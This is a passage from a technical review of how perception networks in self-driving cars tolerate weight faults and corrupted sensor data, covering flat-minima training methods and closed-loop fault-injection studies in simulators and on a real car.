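The network applies a similar repair to its activations. These repairs don't require stored copies of the weights, but they add arithmetic every time the chip uses the weights.

Switching the repair on in an already trained network cut the extra error by 23% on average. It took about twice as much damage to raise the network's prediction error by 5% or by 50% as it did in an unprotected network. With error-correcting memory, it took 1.62 times as much damage for the 5% rise and 1.07 times as much for the 50% rise. However, the regularity raised the error of an undamaged network by 0.3% in the median task and by 11.8% in the worst.

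The tests also assumed that the floating-point scales were safe from flips. The networks were small and had no convolutional layers, so it is still unclear whether a camera network's weights could follow such a strict pattern without making the network less accurate.

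## Does tolerance of changed weights bring tolerance of corrupted inputs?

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, so an error in either can have the same effect on its output. If this carried over to whole networks, a developer could train a network to tolerate small weight changes and get some protection against fog and camera noise as well. Trinh and colleagues built a training method on this idea, starting from an identity for a single neuron:

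w·(x + ε) = (w∘ξ)·x, with ξ = 1 + ε/x

Here ε is what the corruption adds to the input x. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. Scaling each weight by its entry in ξ changes the sum exactly as the corruption does.

For example, weights of 3 and 4 and clean inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of 10. If a corruption adds 0.2 to the first input and −0.1 to the second, the sum becomes 3 × 2.2 + 4 × 0.9 = 10.2. The matching scale factors for the weights are 1 + 0.2/2 = 1.1 and 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9, which change the weights to 3.3 and 3.6. With the clean inputs, these weights also give 3.3 × 2 + 3.6 × 1 = 10.2.

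### Where the match breaks down

The scale factors depend on the input, so the matching weight change usually differs from image to image. Suppose the next inputs are 1 and 2 and the corruption again adds 0.2 and −0.1. The corrupted sum is 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.2, but the changed weights 3.3 and 3.6 give 10.5 on the clean inputs. A convolutional filter has this problem even within one image, because it applies the same weights to different pixels at every position.

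Uniform dimming is an exception. If every pixel loses half its brightness, the factor is 0.5 for all pixels in all images, so halving the first layer's weights has the same effect. Haze changes different pixel values by different factors. If it moves every pixel halfway towards a grey value of 200, a pixel of 100 rises to 150, a factor of 1.5, while a pixel of 20 rises to 110, a factor of 5.5.

The formula is undefined where an input is zero. A weight on a zero input contributes nothing however large it is, so another weight has to change instead. With weights of 3 and 4 and inputs of 2 and 0, a corruption that adds 0.2 and 0.1 to the inputs raises the sum from 6 to 7. Raising the first weight to 3.5 also gives 7. If all the inputs are zero, no weight change can match the corruption. ReLU makes zeros common after the first layer.

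Some weight errors also have no counterpart in sensor data. A flip in the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2^128, which would correspond to a pixel 2^128 times too bright. No camera produces such a pixel, so training on damaged images can't make the first layer tolerant of this fault.

### From one neuron to a whole network

Trinh and colleagues prove a bound for networks with many layers. For any corruption that meets their conditions, some scaling of the weights satisfies:

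loss on corrupted images ≤ loss on clean images with scaled weights + (C/2)·‖ω‖²

Here ω is the list of all weights and C is a constant that depends on the corruption. If the network still does well on clean images after this scaling, and its weights are small, its loss on the corrupted images can't be very high. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The corruption moves every image by at most some fixed distance.
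- The slope of the loss changes gradually as the input changes.
- The training loss curves upwards around the current weights. Trinh and colleagues expect this at the end of training but not throughout it.
- The network is a plain stack of layers, without normalisation or attention.

Most current perception networks do not satisfy the last assumption. The size of C is also unknown, so the bound may be far above the real loss. In addition, the proof finds each scale factor by dividing by the slope of the average training loss with respect to that weight. Those slopes are close to zero near a minimum, so the factors can become very large where the curvature assumption is most plausible.

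Even a tight bound would not determine which scaling to train against. The training method uses random scalings and also assumes that robustness to these simulated changes transfers to real corruptions. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but the evidence for using it comes from experiments.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a more general link in both directions. For each image, a large enough range of weight changes can reproduce the effect of every input change up to a given size. In the neuron above, the weights have length 5 and the inputs have length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the weight changes must be up to 5/2.24 ≈ 2.24 times as long as the input changes. For a whole network, this ratio is its greatest sensitivity to inputs divided by its smallest sensitivity to weights, for the worst image in the dataset.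 If that smallest sensitivity is close to zero, the required range is too large for any network to tolerate.

### Training with randomly scaled weights

The method of Trinh and colleagues is called DAMP, for Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbations. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and split it into several parts.
2. For each part, draw a random factor for every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1, and multiply the weights by these factors.
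3. Calculate how the loss on that part would respond to small changes in the scaled weights.
4. Average the results over all parts and use them to update the original, unscaled weights.

The finished network runs without noise. Training takes about as long as usual, because drawing random numbers and multiplying by them takes very little computation, and each graphics card can process its own part of the batch.

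In tests by Trinh and colleagues, adding random numbers to the weights worked much worse than randomly scaling them. It made networks only slightly more robust to corrupted images than ordinary training did. The rescaling problem probably explains this. Training with additive noise can favour a rescaled copy of the same network, which is less affected by the noise but no better at handling fog. Noise that scales the weights grows with them, so rescaling the network doesn't reduce its effect.

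### How SAM and ASAM look for flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses the most harmful small weight change instead of a random one. It calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights and moves a fixed distance ρ uphill. It then calculates the slope again at that point and uses the result to update the original weights. Because it calculates the slope twice, each update takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

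When two minima have the same loss, and so are equally good under ordinary training, SAM favours the flatter one because its uphill step raises the loss less there.

A random step of the same length as SAM's would reveal much less curvature. The Hessian formula for random noise averages curvature over all directions, of which a network has millions. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along one of a million weights and is flat along the rest, a random step hardly changes that weight, while SAM's step changes almost only that weight.

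SAM still allows the same total change however large the weights are, so rescaling them affects it too. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) allows larger changes to larger weights. Trinh and colleagues show that ASAM's update is nearly the same as training against the most harmful scaling of the weights, which makes ASAM the worst-case version of DAMP. The only difference is one term that both SAM and ASAM leave out to save computation.

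The table gives error rates on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. The vision transformer is a small model trained with only basic image augmentation.

| Training method | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted | Transformer, clean | Transformer, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 28.7 | 66.9 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 23.8 | 55.6 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 23.9 | 55.6 |
| ASAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 24.0 | 55.1 |

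On ResNet-50, DAMP has the lowest error on corrupted images, even though SAM and ASAM trained for twice as long. On the transformer, all four methods trained for about 41 hours, and DAMP, SAM and ASAM had almost the same error. The transformer results come from single runs, so ASAM's half-point lead means little. These comparisons use dropout as the baseline. Compared with plain training on smaller datasets, DAMP lowered the error on every corruption without raising it on clean images.

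The transformer's gain of 11 points is larger than a developer should expect. DAMP also cut the transformer's error on clean images by 5 points, so less than 7 points of the gain came from a smaller gap between clean and corrupted images. When Trinh and colleagues trained the same transformer with strong image augmentation, DAMP lowered the error on corrupted images only from 44.7% to 43.2%. Teams that build driving networks already augment their images, so the smaller gain is probably more relevant to them.

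### Why a flat minimum guarantees so little

Training searches for weights where the loss, averaged over many images, is low and flat. The loss on a single image can still be steep, and a car depends on the network being right about the image its camera has just taken.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a mistake in a published safety guarantee. Walter and others had derived a formula that uses the flatness of a classifier's last layer to calculate how much an input can change without harm. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two belong to class A and one to class B, so the best possible classifier gives A a probability of two thirds. At that point, the slopes of the three losses are nonzero but cancel out. If the input of a class A example drops from 1 to 0.99, its loss rises by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula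 allows.

The problem also appears in trained networks. Opazo tested five image classifiers on 2,048 test images and shifted the last layer's input features in a harmful direction by 0.1% of their length. In all 10,240 cases, the loss rose by more than the flatness formula predicted. The slope term that the formula leaves out was typically about 11 times as large as the term it keeps.

Opazo's corrected bound includes the slope:

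rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the features, g is the slope of the loss for that one image, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The bound is valid, but it applies to changes in the features. To use it for fog, a developer would also need to know how much fog can change the features, which depends on the earlier layers.

### Training for noisy hardware

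An obvious way to protect the weights themselves is to add noise to them during training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a common countermeasure on analogue chips and extends it to noise that varies, for example with temperature. Developers normally match the training noise to the noise they expect from the chip. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues asked whether matching is best, and whether SAM would protect the weights better than random noise.

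The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Random weight perturbation (RWP) here adds new Gaussian noise to the weights for every batch, then uses the gradient at the noisy weights to update the clean weights. The noise is proportional to the largest weight in each filter. This imitates how analogue chips store weights and prevents the network from reducing the noise's relative effect by scaling up its weights. In the table, σ is the noise level during testing, and each entry is the accuracy for a method's best setting. Ordinary training reached 79.3% accuracy without noise.

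| Training method | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| RWP | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM, gradually increased | 79.5 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| RWP, gradually increased | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |

SAM works better than RWP against weak noise but worse against strong noise. Jacobson and colleagues trace this weakness to large steps early in training, which quickly move the network into a very flat region where the loss is still high and the slopes are too small for training to progress. Starting with no perturbation and gradually increasing it reduces the problem (last two rows).

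They also recommend training with more noise than the chip will have. Their bound has one term that rises with the training noise and another that falls, so the best training noise can be higher than the chip's expected noise. The measured benefit depends heavily on the chip's noise. At σ = 0.07, training with 0.08 instead of 0.07 raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4%, but at σ = 0.02 the best higher setting raised it by 0.01 points.

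Clean accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop training. During ordinary training, accuracy with clean weights kept rising, while accuracy with weight noise of σ = 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. A developer who picks the version with the best clean accuracy may therefore get one that tolerates weight drift poorly.

Jacobson and colleagues then simulated two kinds of analogue memory. With resistive memory, which has large errors, ordinary training reached 65.6% accuracy and gradually increased RWP reached 74.3%. With SONOS, a type of flash memory, ordinary training reached 79.3% and gradually increased SAM reached 80.8%. The ordinary network also scored 79.3% without noise, so the SONOS errors had not lowered its accuracy. SAM's lead there probably reflects its better accuracy on clean weights, which was up to 81.2%, although Jacobson and colleagues count the result as evidence that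 SAM helps on low-noise hardware.

Some evidence suggests that SAM helps with both kinds of error. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on corrupted images. SAM raised accuracy on these images from 48.1% to 51.5%, a much smaller gain than the 10 points it added under weight noise of σ = 0.05. Part of this smaller gain may come from better accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under weather corruptions was 85.2% both with and without SAM.

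### Does training on altered images protect the weights?

The reverse question is whether training a network to cope with damaged images also makes it less sensitive to weight changes. Yoo and Yoon trained a network on CIFAR-100 with five kinds of image augmentation and measured how well it tolerated both. DeepAug and StyleAug use other neural networks to modify the images, while the other three alter or mix them more directly. Lower figures are better in both columns.

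| Augmentation | Sensitivity to random weight noise | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 1.87 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 1.67 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 1.40 | 35.1 |
| DeepAug | 2.38 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 3.39 | 70.9 |

The two columns give almost the same ranking, which is the clearest sign in this literature that one kind of tolerance can accompany the other. But the comparison covers only six networks, and the result depends on how Yoo and Yoon measure flatness. DeepAug is the flattest by another of their measures, although it made corrupted images harder to classify.

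Their explanation is that augmentation flattens the loss when it produces some images very close to the originals. This fits the failures of DeepAug and StyleAug on CIFAR-100, where neither produces such images. But it doesn't explain the size of the gains. PixMix produces far fewer close copies than AugMix and still does better, and on the full ImageNet dataset AugMix lowered the corruption error by only 0.03 points.

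Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by altering each training image by a small amount chosen to do the most harm. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested this method on a small network for handwritten digits. It left the network at least as sensitive to harmful weight changes as ordinary training did, and training against weight changes did not protect the network against altered images.

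Their error formulas suggest why tolerance of changed weights and tolerance of corrupted inputs only partly overlap. The layers after a changed weight amplify image errors and weight errors in the same way. The weights in earlier layers also amplify an image error, while the size of a weight error depends on the values arriving at the damaged layer. When Tsai and colleagues penalised both kinds of error growth during training, the network became more robust to combined changes in inputs and weights.

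*On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same conflict for ordinary photographs. In simulations of ResNets running on analogue chips, the adversarially trained networks lost about twice as much accuracy on clean images as the others. Signals inside the adversarially trained networks were weaker relative to the noise. The chip's errors improved accuracy under strong attacks, partly because the attacker had designed the attacks for an exact digital copy of the network. This benefit is unlikely to carry over to weather such as fog, which isn't designed to fool a network.

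These results can still be consistent with the finding in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) that more robust networks sit in flatter minima. That study compared adversarially trained networks with one another and measured flatness on attacked images. The most robust of these networks can sit in the flattest minima of the group even if the whole group tolerates weight faults worse than ordinary networks do.

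### Pruned networks with dead weights

Networks in vehicles often have to be small, so developers shrink them by pruning, which removes the least important weights. With fewer weights left, each fault might do more harm. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this by training a three-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, pruning up to 80% of its weights and retraining it. They then set increasing shares of the remaining weights to zero, to imitate memory cells stuck at that value.

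Adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were dead. The adversarially trained networks also had 15 rounds of training instead of 10. Some of the gap may come from the extra rounds, since Jacobson and colleagues found that long ordinary training can reduce noise tolerance.

The effect of pruning is harder to interpret. The table shows the mean accuracy of adversarially trained networks on clean images over five runs, with the standard deviation.

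| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4 | 70.4 ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4 | 80.9 ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4 | 89.1 ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 |

Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning has little effect on fault tolerance. But the averages differ by up to 23 points, and the runs vary so much that five are too few to tell whether moderate pruning helps or makes no difference. With 80% of the weights set to zero, every network was close to guessing. The faults only set weights to zero, which is a milder error than a bit flip that makes a weight enormous.

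SAM, which searches for flat minima, takes a step of fixed total length, and in a pruned network only the surviving weights can move. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, calculate that the average change over the original number of weights therefore shrinks to √(1 − s) times its unpruned value, where s is the share of weights removed. To compensate, they lengthen the step, by a factor of about 3.2 at 90% pruning. Together with a new rule for choosing which weights to remove, this made heavily pruned classifiers more accurate on corrupted images than existing pruning methods did.

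### The missing tests on driving networks

Of the tasks studied in this research, object detection is the closest to driving. *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (2023) combines pruning with a search for flat minima, and its detectors did better on corrupted images than detectors pruned in other ways. Han and colleagues tested slimmed-down lidar detectors on corrupted scans but did not change the weights of the finished detectors.

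None of these experiments measures how well a BEV network trained with DAMP, SAM or RWP performs in snow, with a dead camera or with missing lidar beams. Gains on classifiers may not carry over, because a driving network also has to output distances and sizes, and a small shift in a feature can change an object's predicted position without changing its predicted class. These methods seem unlikely to help much with missing sensors. Training on corrupted images barely helped BEVFormer with dead cameras, and random weight scaling adds no information about the missing view either.

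Tests that combine changed weights with corrupted inputs are also missing. Drift in analogue memory lasts for weeks, so a car with drifted weights will eventually drive through fog. When fog affected BEVFusion's camera and lidar together, performance fell by more than the sum of the two separate losses, and the same could happen when fog is combined with drift.

Xie and colleagues already have two versions of BEVFormer, one trained on clean images and one on corrupted images. An experiment could add the same relative noise to the weights of both, with no new training, and compare how much their detection scores fall. This would show whether the version that handles snow better also handles weight drift better.

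## When does a perception error make the vehicle drive wrongly?

Almost every result so far comes from recorded data. A network processes a damaged image, researchers score the output, and the next recorded image is the same whatever the network produced. In a closed-loop test, the network's output steers the vehicle, which changes the network's next input. Such a test can measure whether an error makes the vehicle leave its lane or hit something.

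### Why a lower detection score need not mean a crash

A detection score averages over many frames, so it can't distinguish scattered errors from long runs of them. Two detectors, A and B, could each process ten frames a second and find cars 80% of the time. Detector A misses every car in a random fifth of the frames, while detector B misses the same one of five cars in every frame.

Driving systems usually include a tracker, which keeps a detected object in memory and predicts its position for a few frames when the detector misses it. Suppose the tracker drops a car only after five misses in a row. The chance that detector A misses a car in all five of a given run of frames is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The tracker can't compensate for detector B's misses, because the missing car was never in its memory.

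Smoothing has a similar effect. A simple smoother combines its last estimate with the new measurement:

new estimate = 0.8 × last estimate + 0.2 × new measurement

Suppose the measurement is the car's distance from the centre of its lane. If one frame is wrong by 1 metre, the smoothed estimate is off by 20 centimetres, and ten frames later by only 2 centimetres. If every frame has its own random error, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of the error to a third. But if every frame is wrong by the same 0.5 metres, the estimate is off by 0.45 metres after ten frames and soon by almost 0.5 metres. The controller steers until the estimated distance is zero, so the car ends up about half a metre from the centre. A 2-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre-wide lane would have about 0.25 metres to spare on one side.

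A changed weight can cause this kind of lasting bias because it acts on every frame. The size of the error may still vary with the scene, and a fault in a rarely used part of the network can stay hidden for a long time.

Whether an error matters also depends on the car's safety margin at that moment. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the margin as:

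δ = d_safe − d_stop

d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels while braking to a halt. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², d_stop is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If a stationary car is 60 metres ahead, the margin, d_safe − d_stop, is 20 metres. The vehicle covers 2 metres per frame, so the detector can miss the car for ten frames before the margin reaches zero, but if the car is 42 metres ahead, the margin is only 2 metres and one missed frame uses it up.

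### Which false detections cause collisions?

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) changes the list of objects that the perception system passes to the control software, rather than the sensor inputs, so its results don't depend on whether fog, a broken camera or a changed weight caused the error. In the simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street through a gap between five cars that have the right of way. The paper reports 18,356 runs, about half of them with injected errors.

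| Error in the object list | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injected errors |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| A region 40–60° wide is blank | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated by 5–25° | 2.52 |
| A vehicle that doesn't exist appears | 2.23 |
| The data are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Even in tests of missing-vehicle errors, only about 5–6% of runs ended in a collision, compared with roughly 1% without injected errors. But these figures understate the danger of an error that actually occurs. For permanent errors, the program decided once per run whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%, and on average more than 80% of those runs contained no error. For the same reason, the results don't show whether permanent errors are worse than intermittent ones, which the program could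 switch on and off throughout a run.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors cut the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. This result is odd because whether injection was on or off explains 28% of the variation in distance, and adding the error probability leaves that figure at 28%. If the errors had caused the drop, a 50% probability should have reduced the distance much more than a 1% probability. Switching on the injection software may itself have changed how the car drove. Collisions depended strongly on the error probability, so the collision figures are more believable.

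### Simulated driving with bad sensor data

Some of the researchers who defined the safety margin also built AVFI, an early tool for injecting faults closer to their source. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) connected a driving network to CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. Noise, water drops and blocked patches in the camera image made trip success more variable. Delaying the network's commands sharply increased the number of traffic violations per kilometre. The longest delay was 30 frames, or 2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The tool can also add noise to the network's weights, but the published results cover only camera faults and delays.

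Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The simulated car started at 60 miles per hour behind another vehicle. In 5,640 runs, they set a fault to start when the situation became dangerous, for example when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In another 5,640, the fault started at a random time. Getting too close, leaving the lane or stopping on an empty road counted as a hazard.

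Hazards followed 35.8% of the faults that started in dangerous situations and 29.0% of those that started at random times. The table gives the rates for some of the fault types.

| Fault | Hazards, dangerous moment (%) | Hazards, random time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane position | 99.8 | 78.3 |
| Rain in the image | 92.9 | 67.5 |
| Mud or snow on the camera | 51.4 | 37.0 |
| Fog in the image | 0.0 | 0.5 |
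| Random errors in radar data | 35.6 | 54.2 |
| Non-existent vehicle on radar | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| Wrong distance from the camera | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rates are this high partly because the faults lasted a long time. Faults with a random start time lasted until the end of the run, while faults with a chosen start time ended when the dangerous situation did. This difference probably explains why errors in radar data were worse with random timing. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of timing and duration, and may understate how much timing matters.

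The last row shows that a perception output can be badly wrong without consequences if the controller hardly uses it. This version of openpilot relied mainly on radar to follow the vehicle ahead, so a wrong distance from the camera had no effect on the driving. The steering, however, had no second source for the lane position.

The image results are weak evidence about openpilot itself. Its vision network was not open source at the time, so Rubaiyat and colleagues built a substitute lane detector with a hidden layer of ten neurons. The difference between rain and fog was measured on that substitute. The rates for wrong lane positions don't have this problem, because those errors were introduced after the detector.

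### One wrong value at the worst moment

Jha and colleagues injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu and found that they rarely affected driving. In 2,400 simulated drives with the NVIDIA system, they flipped bits in the graphics processor. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and none caused a hazard. Software crashes and hangs were more common, at 7.35%. The software misclassified some objects for up to eight frames in a row, but the car still drove safely.

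Three things can keep a perception error from making the vehicle drive wrongly. The software recalculates everything many times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the car's motion. Sensor fusion and output smoothing partly reduce any remaining effect. And in most traffic situations, the car has enough room for a small mistake.

Longer faults came closer to causing harm. The team replaced outputs of the software with random values for 10 to 100 frames, or about 1 to 13 seconds at the simulation's 7.5 frames a second. The Baidu car's largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.70 metres, still below the 0.80 metres that counted as a hazard. Some runs became hazardous when the team used extreme values instead of random ones. In one, full throttle for 30 frames left the car too little time to brake.

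The team then looked for single-frame faults that could cause a hazard. Each Baidu scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, such as a vanished obstacle or full throttle, for a total of 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. DriveFI, the team's tool, instead uses a statistical model of how each value in the software affects the next ones. For every possible fault, it predicts the car's speed and heading one step later and recalculates the margin δ. A fault is a candidate if it reduces δ from positive to zero or below.

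Across three city scenarios, this took less than four hours and produced 561 candidates. In simulation, 460 of them caused hazards, nearly all of them collisions with a pedestrian. The candidates were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typically, a pedestrian had just appeared in the car's model of its surroundings, the car was starting to brake, or it was on a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. One scenario had no critical frames, because all the traffic was in other lanes.

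These 460 faults are about 0.16% of all possible single faults in the three scenarios, so random selection would find one about once in 640 attempts. A few hundred harmless runs are therefore weak evidence that a car is safe. The search also shows where single errors do the most harm. The throttle command accounted for 24% of the candidates, and the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion accounted for 15%. No candidate involved the camera's own object classification, presumably because fusion can still correct it.

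### A faulty weight in the driving network

The faults that DriveFI selected lasted for one frame. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues instead changed a stored weight and let the car drive with it. They used the CARLA simulator to test the networks in Learning by Cheating, an academic system that drives without human help, and openpilot, which works in more than 250 car models.

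Each test flipped two bits of one 32-bit weight before a drive along a curved road in cloudy weather. The team tested 1,000 weights chosen at random, as well as the 500 and the 50 weights that most affect each network's accuracy. The figures are percentages of drives.

| Outcome | No fault | Random weight | Top 500 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating: hazard | 0 | 5.9 | 12 | 14 |
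| Learning by Cheating: accident | 0 | 5.9 | 12 | 14 |
| openpilot: hazard | 0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| openpilot: accident | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| openpilot: control returned to driver | 0 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 18.3 |

With Learning by Cheating, every hazard ended in an accident, and hazards typically began within one or two seconds. Random faults in openpilot caused fewer than half as many hazards and very few accidents, but openpilot handed control back to the driver in about a fifth of the drives. Its low accident rate therefore depends on a driver who is ready to take over.

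The random column is the better guide to accidental faults, because a particle strike is no more likely to hit an important weight than an unimportant one. The 5.9% for Learning by Cheating is close to the 6.25% (2/32) of double flips that include the top exponent bit. One would expect about this result if nearly all of those flips caused a crash and nearly all the others had no effect.

Schmedding and colleagues chose double bit flips because standard error-correcting memory can't correct them. In a car with such memory, the computer would still detect the error and could reload the weights. The accident rates apply to a car that keeps driving with the faulty weights.

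Capping activations with Ranger helped the Learning by Cheating driving network, but only if enough layers followed the fault. For two faults in earlier layers, capping cut the accident rate from 100% to 0%. For two faults in the last layers, accidents still occurred in 100% and 78% of drives, because the capped value was almost the network's output.

Learning by Cheating also has separate branches for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane. In one test, a fault in the left-turn branch misplaced one of the five points that mark the car's path, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. The same fault would have no effect on a long straight road, so a weight error can be present for hours before it affects the driving.

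### From single images to a lane-keeping car

In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic by using an automotive-grade simulator that models the car's motion in more detail. The perception network, YOLOP, guides one function that keeps the car centred in its lane and another that steers it back when it drifts towards the edge. The nine scenarios cover a straight road, a winding road and a road with an obstacle, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

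The TIARA method first flips bits in the weights while the network processes single images, and finds the layers where faults change the lane position or another driving measure. It then simulates complete drives only for faults in those layers. This cut the computing time by a factor of up to 43.

The tests covered more than 7.14 million bit flips. Between 0.2% and 0.9% of them, all in the backbone and the output branches, seriously disturbed the driving. This is well below the 2.6% for random faults in openpilot, but the figures are hard to compare because the bit flips, the networks and the definitions of failure all differ.

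The first step could discard faults that look harmless in single images but build up during a drive. Hegde and colleagues limit this risk by counting any change in a driving measure as an effect. They also repeated tests with the perception system running on real hardware and found equivalent vulnerabilities. This result supports their simulation of the computer, but the road was still virtual.

### A real car with corrupted sensor data

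Researchers rarely run such tests on real roads. Road tests take a lot of time and money and put people and vehicles at risk, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) did run them on real roads, at 20 km/h, in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

The test car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove along a public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. Onboard software altered the live camera or lidar data before it reached the driving system. The camera-based system was a single neural network that turned each image directly into a steering command. The lidar-based system grouped points into objects by geometry, without a neural network, and passed the objects to a planner.

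The study covers 72 corruptions, 41 for the camera and 31 for the lidar. The team measured each one in three ways: by applying it to recorded data and comparing the outputs with the normal ones, by replaying the recordings on the car's own computer (a hardware-in-the-loop test), and by driving the car.

The replay measured only processing time, so its results could not predict how the car would drive. It ruled out 5 camera and 11 lidar corruptions that were too slow to run live, including a simulated snowfall that took about 35 seconds per scan.

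On the road, 15 of the remaining 36 camera corruptions made the car fail at one or more severities. The car steered too much or too little in bends, hit obstacles, or swerved so wildly at the start that the run could not continue. Of the 20 lidar corruptions, 16 caused failures, mostly collisions, and 6 of those caused failures at all three severities.

The recorded data were a poor guide to which corruptions would cause trouble:

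| Corruption | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the image | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression | Steering error 0.35 | Failed at three of five severities |
| Coarse pixels | Steering error 0.10 | Failed at the highest severity |
| Lidar points removed at random | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest severity |
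| Sudden large errors in lidar points | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

The steering error is the mean squared difference from the normal command. Across all the camera tests, its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. None of the five camera settings that looked worst on recorded data was among the five worst on the road, compared with two of the five for the lidar.

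Chance probably explains part of this mismatch. The team ran 119 drives for roughly as many combinations of corruption and severity, so nearly every result comes from a single drive. A car that narrowly misses a parked vehicle once might hit it the next time.

The timing of missed detections may also explain some driving errors. In lidar runs that the car finished, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres. But during the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path. Tracking should bridge such gaps, so apparently either this system's tracking was too weak or the gaps came when the car had no safety margin left.

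Retraining the steering network on corrupted images helped it drive the full route with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The retrained network finished all 12 drives, and the original finished one. Both networks had learned to drive on this same street, however, so the result may not hold on an unfamiliar one. Training on synthetic corruptions also helped little with real night images.

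Simulated corruptions can also be misleading. The original network coped with simulated raindrops at the highest severity but failed in all three drives with real ones. The drives with real drops used a longer route, which may account for some of the difference.

### Do these results apply to commercial cars?

None of these tests involves a car that people can buy. Hegde and colleagues themselves criticise CARLA and similar simulators for oversimplifying how vehicles move and for supporting too few kinds of sensor. The real car had an unusually simple steering network and a lidar system without any neural network. Commercial cars probably have better tracking, more redundancy and protected memory, which would hide more errors.

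The objection is right that rates such as the 5.9% for Learning by Cheating or the 16 failures out of 20 for the lidar system can't be carried over to a production car, but they could be too low as well as too high. At the braking rate used earlier, a car travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 3 metres. It would need much more distance on a fast road, so the same lost detection would be far more dangerous there. The simulated drives were also short, and although DriveFI found critical moments in fewer than 1% of frames, a fleet of a million cars would meet such moments every day.

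The objection is weaker against the general pattern. The openpilot weight tests used the network from a product that people drive with, and DriveFI ran on industrial software. Lasting errors get past a smoother as a matter of arithmetic, whichever simulator is used. The Waymo collision in Phoenix also fits the pattern that timing matters, since the perception error did harm only because several other conditions coincided.

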